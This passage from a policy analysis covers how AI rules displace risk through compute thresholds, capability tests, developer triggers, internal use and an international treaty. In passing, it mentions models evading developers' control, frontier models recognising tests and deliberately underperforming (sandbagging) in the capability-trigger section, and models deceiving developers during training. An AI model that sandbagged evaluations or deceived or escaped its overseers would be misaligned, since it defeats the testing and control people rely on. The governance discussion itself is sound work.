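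Companies do seem to be considering internal use, but not mainly because of these laws. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worried the strongest models could not be released safely, and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If so, rules tied to release might add to the time models spend inside the company.

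The relative risk, q, of internal use depends on the type of danger. Keeping a model inside a company greatly reduces the chance that the public will misuse it. But it does nothing to stop the model from evading its developers' control, and if the company uses the model to build its successor, problems could carry over to the successor before outsiders have tested either model. For these risks, q could be close to 1 or higher. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

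### A pause in pretraining

Anthropic has also tried restricting one stage of development voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. No incident prompted it, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

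Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using a model, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that a six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

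The estimate is low because only the pretraining run stops. Researchers can keep testing algorithms and improving existing models, and some of what they learn may make the postponed run more efficient. A pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to fix its security, since Amodei's stated purpose for this pause is not only to delay capabilities.

The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. They estimate that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it continued as AI took over more of the research. The comparison somewhat favors the wait, because it would apply to every new model, while the pretraining pause happens only once.

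Even a longer wait has limited effects. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate when AI would far surpass people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone this by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each AI model helps researchers build the next, but they are limited because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

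These forecasts come from a single model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They may also omit other changes at the company. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could slow its progress more than postponing one training run, because those researchers could no longer work on the substitutes.

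## How to design AI rules that displace less risk

AI developers can often reach the same result by another route, such as training more efficiently, running a model for longer or keeping it inside the company. Lawmakers can't close every route, but they can look for the important ones before deciding what a rule should cover.

### Steps for a drafter

The drafter should start by naming the harm, because q depends on it. Keeping a model internal, for example, has a low q if the worry is public misuse, but not if the worry is that the model could escape its developers' control.

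The drafter can then list the routes to that harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and running a model for longer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer could use hundreds of small models on one task, or combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous biology knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

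Each route needs its own estimate of d and q. With several routes, the formula for the effect of a rule becomes

change in harm = S × (d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + d₃q₃ + … − 1).

These invented figures show how a drafter might use it:

| Route | d | q | Share of the harm put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the work abroad | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Running smaller models for longer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Keeping models internal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

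The three routes put back 74 percent of the harm, so the rule still reduces it by 26 percent. If lawmakers extended the rule to internal models, and half of the internal work stopped while half moved abroad, the total would fall only slightly, to 69 percent. If all of the internal work moved abroad, the total would rise to 84 percent, and it would have been better to leave internal models out of the rule. Closing a route can therefore increase harm if the work moves to a riskier one.

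Nobody will know these values precisely, so a drafter should check whether high and low guesses change the conclusion. The drafter should estimate erosion separately, since d does not include it.

After choosing what the rule applies to, the drafter should plan how to detect displacement. Regulators need figures from before the rule starts, such as how many large training runs companies carry out, in which countries, and how long they use models internally before release. They also need some information about work the rule doesn't cover. The US pathogen policy already requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report certain privately funded experiments. An AI law could similarly require large developers to report each year how many models they have below the threshold.

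### Five things a rule can attach to

The trigger for an AI rule can be a method, an input, a capability, a use or a developer. A capability trigger is a form of outcome-based rule that depends on what a model can do. A use trigger depends on what someone does with the model, such as screening job applicants.

| Trigger | Ease of measurement | Timing | Cost to harmless work | Exposure to displacement |
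|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Easy if the definition is clear | Before training | High if the method has many uses | High, because developers can change method |
| Input | Fairly easy for training compute | Before training | Low at first, but rises as computing gets cheaper | Moderate, with rapid erosion |
| Capability | Hard | Usually after training | Low for harmless models, apart from the cost of testing | Low if the tests work |
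| Use | Easy for some uses, hard for others | Usually at deployment | High if the list of uses is broad | Low between methods, but users may hide what they do |
| Developer | Fairly easy from company accounts | Before training | Low for small companies | Work can move to smaller or foreign companies |

*The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), by the law professor Paul Ohm, makes a strong case for laws that name particular technologies. In 1994 Congress, thinking mostly of digital telephone networks, required telecommunications companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. The law used general wording, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and some internet calls. Ohm objects that such a law gradually loses its connection to the evidence lawmakers considered. A law that names its technology stops applying when people switch to something else, so lawmakers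 have to study the replacement before regulating it. He compares this to a sunset clause under which the law expires when technology changes.

Letting rules expire works for surveillance partly because the US Constitution still limits searches when a statute no longer applies. Once an AI rule expired, a company might face little more than liability for negligence, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Companies could also make the rule expire sooner by changing their methods, much as crop developers switched to the gene gun. Ohm writes only about surveillance and warns against treating either kind of law as a general principle.

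*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, recommends using one input, training compute, as a first filter. Developers can't train a model without compute, and regulators can verify the amount afterwards. Crossing the threshold would lead to closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous abilities, but wouldn't determine whether the model is dangerous. The law would also need a way to update the threshold.

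Compute is better suited to this modest role than to a ban, but even a filter can miss important models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also point out that compute could be hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and any learning a model does after release. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one and not the other.

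A capability trigger follows the harm most closely. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes using one alongside slower measures of risk. Controls would tighten as soon as a model crossed a preset danger level, however the developer had made the model.

However, capability tests are not reliable enough for a law to depend on them alone. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some tests and deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Wang and colleagues write that an evaluator can check a hiring tool against a known set of applicants and outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Evaluators often use multiple-choice questions instead, which may be a poor measure of how the model performs in real work.

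Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Lawmakers can require tests, but then they need another trigger to determine who must run them.

Keeping a rule's criteria secret would make it harder for developers to design models around them. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". But companies that can't tell what is allowed may abandon harmless work, a problem microbiologists also fear from vague pathogen rules.

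Wang and colleagues are the main advocates here of regulating uses of AI. They want lawmakers to look at the whole "risk chain" behind a harm, including protections outside the AI system. For a biological weapon, that chain might include the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. A rule requiring those companies to check their customers would apply regardless of which AI model a customer had used, or whether they had used one at all.

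The main objection to rules on use is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the product. A model might deceive its developers during training, and its eventual users would have little chance of detecting it. Use rules can also cover far too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

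Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment compares AI companies with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make its products risky overnight. An AI company can likewise change a model after release, connect it to new tools, or fail to protect it from theft. A rule for the whole company can cover all of this without defining what counts as a new model.

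Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the set of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do. A company might split its spending across subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one. With so few companies at the frontier, this would also be easy to notice.

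The rule would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier. Even then, they would want special rules for the largest developers, whose models may be the first to pose new kinds of risk.

### Combining triggers and keeping them current

A law can combine triggers so that one makes up for another's weakness, but a great deal depends on whether it joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each miss a fifth of dangerous models, and do so independently. A rule that applies only when a model meets both triggers covers

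0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent

of dangerous models. A rule that applies when a model meets either one covers

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent.

The second rule also covers more models that are harmless. In practice the misses would probably overlap, because a secretive and very efficient laboratory might escape both triggers. The true figure would then be lower than 96 percent.

If regulators test only the models that a filter catches, the duties triggered by the test apply only to models that meet both criteria. The filter should therefore have a low threshold and be cheap to comply with, while the expensive duties should depend on the test.

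Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping its next model just below the threshold, but the law would still not cover a company that never crossed it.

The EU's AI Act has several of these features. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. These provisions let regulators correct for a threshold that covers too many or too few models without a new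 law, but regulators have to use them. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

Scheduled reviews put pressure on regulators to update thresholds. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a fixed threshold is too high by a factor of 6 after one year and 216 after three. Mehta proposes reviewing what companies must report at least yearly, with an emergency procedure for new dangers. That seems a sensible minimum for thresholds too. Automatic yearly cuts would be faster, but they could cover harmless models if efficiency gains slowed, so regulators should be able to stop them.

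### Covering internal use and inference

Companies often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Mehta proposes a system for these models based on banking rules, under which banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. A company would score each model as

compute at risk = C × A × R,

where C is its effective training compute, A is how independently it can act and R is how widely it could do damage. A and R run from 0 to 1. Take a model with a C of 10^26, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.1, which scores 5 × 10^24. If the company then connects it to ten times as many systems, the score rises tenfold although nobody has trained it further. Higher scores would bring stricter isolation, more testing and independent audits.

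The score depends heavily on judgements about A and R. A very capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, even though a mistake could quickly expose it to the outside world. Mehta would therefore set a minimum R for highly capable models. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot in the US. A company worried about its score would have reason to choose low values for A and R, so outsiders would need to check them.

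Mehta would also count an hour of testing by an expert with full access to the model as five hours of testing through its ordinary interface. Better access may help testers find hidden abilities, but more hours will not help much if the model detects every test.

The EU, US and UK measures Ansari reviewed count only training compute, so a model below the threshold stays uncovered however long it runs. The simplest correction is to lower the training threshold. If a model that answers quickly needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain a dangerous ability, and longer reasoning would let a model reach it with a tenth of the training, the threshold should be 10^25 FLOP. Ansari suggests that inference might make up for a factor of 100 in training compute, but Ruiloba Portilla's data make a factor of about ten more plausible. Ruiloba Portilla also thinks thresholds should allow for these gains.

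Regulators could also monitor how people use models. Cloud companies could keep records of heavy use and check the identity of customers who buy a lot of computing, as banks do with their customers. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 build on existing commercial technology. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

The technology exists, but it might not stop a determined opponent. Ansari judges these measures ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill, and finds none adequate against a government with advanced capabilities. Fine-tuning a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company's own controls may survive.

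Monitoring inference also intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring training does not, because people's questions can reveal their illnesses, finances or business plans. It could also cause displacement, because a user who dislikes being watched can download a model and run it privately, where no company can see or refuse a dangerous request. For a malicious user, q could then be above 1 even if the downloaded model is somewhat weaker. Regulators could limit both problems by collecting only totals for most customers and examining individual requests only when there are signs of serious misuse.

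### Supporting safer substitutes

A rule will displace less risk if the people it affects have something safer to do. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet nuclear researchers a peaceful alternative to weapons development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed AI agreement cites the centre as a precedent.

Suppose a rule stops the work of 100 AI researchers, each causing one unit of harm, and 50 of them would move to secret projects that are twice as risky. Those projects would cause 100 units of harm, so total harm would not change. If grants persuaded 30 of the 50 to take up safe work instead, the remaining 20 would cause 40 units, and total harm would fall by 60.

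Those 30 are hard to identify. A fund open to everyone might have to pay all 100 researchers, including many who would never have joined a secret project. The fund might still be worth the cost if a single secret project could cause a catastrophe. Governments could also reserve public computing for narrow systems, such as ones that diagnose disease, so that researchers who want to do useful work have less reason to build general-purpose models.

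### A treaty that also restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, makes the broadest proposal. Its treaty would be led by the US and China and would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The paper explains that a limit on computing would not be enough, because developers could make up for it with better algorithms.

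The treaty's own numbers show the problem. Countries would have to move any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the training limit. An unmonitored group of that size is therefore a small threat at first. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same group could match that result in about ten months using next year's methods, and in about 50 days using those of the year after. Scher and colleagues assume only a threefold gain, but still expect household computers to become dangerous eventually if research continues. They also point out that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

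The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient chips, training spread over many locations, and methods that greatly increase general abilities or reduce the computing needed. Officials could monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Countries would have to stop people within their borders from doing or sharing prohibited research. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, could continue.

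Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their proposal would greatly harm open science. A paper like DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3 might be illegal, although the same methods help universities with few chips and reduce electricity use. Researchers could not check or build on prohibited results, and some might avoid permitted topics for fear of breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would also give up useful AI, impose losses on industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think uncontrolled development would be worse.

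It would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a better algorithm may leave no trace outside a notebook. The proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of secret research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that small number becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of the research.

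Work could also move to countries that refused to join an international agreement. Members could respond with export controls and sanctions or, in an extreme case, cyber or military attacks on a project building superhuman AI. Such an attack could start a war. A pause by one country alone would not solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

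The treaty has good provisions for keeping its limits current. According to MIRI, a technical body could update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the US or China. The body's head could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days, and members would review the whole treaty every three years. National AI laws could use the same combination of quick technical changes and slower political review without restricting any research.

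### One rule drafted three ways

Suppose lawmakers want safeguards on any model that could give a beginner substantial help in causing mass harm, for instance by making a pandemic pathogen. Assume that training a model to that level takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, it will take 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 8 × 10^24 after two. At $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, the training would cost $420 million today, $70 million after one year and about $12 million after two.

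They consider three drafts:

- **Compute only.** Safeguards apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- **Capability only.** Every developer must test its models, and safeguards apply to any model that shows the dangerous ability.
- **Developer plus capability.** Only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must test their models, including internal ones. Safeguards apply to any that show the ability.

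Four invented models show the differences:

| Model | Compute only | Capability only | Developer plus capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model from a large company today, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Caught | Caught if the test works | Caught if the test works |
| Dangerous model from a large company in one year, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Caught if the test works | Caught if the test works |
| Dangerous model from a small company in two years, 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Caught if the company obeys and the test works | Missed |
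| Harmless weather model from a public laboratory, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Needs safeguards | Needs a test | Not covered |

The compute-only draft is the easiest to enforce, but it fails within a year and burdens the weather model. The capability-only draft covers the most dangerous models in principle. But if developers release 1,000 models a year and each test costs $200,000, testing costs $200 million a year, much of it for small developers with harmless models. Some developers would ignore the rule, and regulators would struggle to find them.

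The third draft is much cheaper. If ten companies each build five models a year, testing costs $10 million a year. The draft also still covers large companies' models as they become more efficient to train, because the duty to test does not depend on compute. It is weak on small companies, and this weakness matters more each year as training becomes cheaper.

The third draft looks best for now, with an added requirement that any other developer test its model if the training run exceeds a compute filter. Lawmakers could set the filter at a tenth of the estimated requirement, to allow for longer inference, and update it yearly. It would start at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fall to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, low enough to cover the small company. The public laboratory would have to pay for a test, but its weather model would not need the safeguards.

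The filter can't keep falling indefinitely. After two years it would apply to training runs costing about $1.2 million, and after five years to runs costing about $5,000, when regulators would be trying to supervise hobbyists. Efficiency gains may be smaller in small training runs, which would delay the problem. Lawmakers should still use the time to strengthen protections that don't depend on finding every model, such as checks on DNA orders and better defences against outbreaks.

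### When a narrow rule is enough

A narrow rule with a single trigger works well if the substitutes are poor, because most people affected will stop instead of switching. For example, a limit on very large training runs would suit any ability that smaller models cannot reach even with long inference. Regulators would need to keep testing smaller models to find out when that changed.

A narrow rule can also be right when the substitute is safer. Suppose a law bans companies from publishing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons, but lets them offer the same models through a monitored online service. Many companies would switch, so d would be high. But companies running such a service could refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a faulty model, which would keep q low for this kind of misuse. Extending the ban to the online service would remove the safer option, along with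 most of the models' benefits.

If a risky substitute will take years to develop, a narrow rule can prevent harm in the meantime. The rule should expire before the substitute is likely to arrive, so that lawmakers must reconsider it while it still works. In AI, the computing needed for a given result can fall tenfold in little more than a year, so a rule may need to expire within a year or two.
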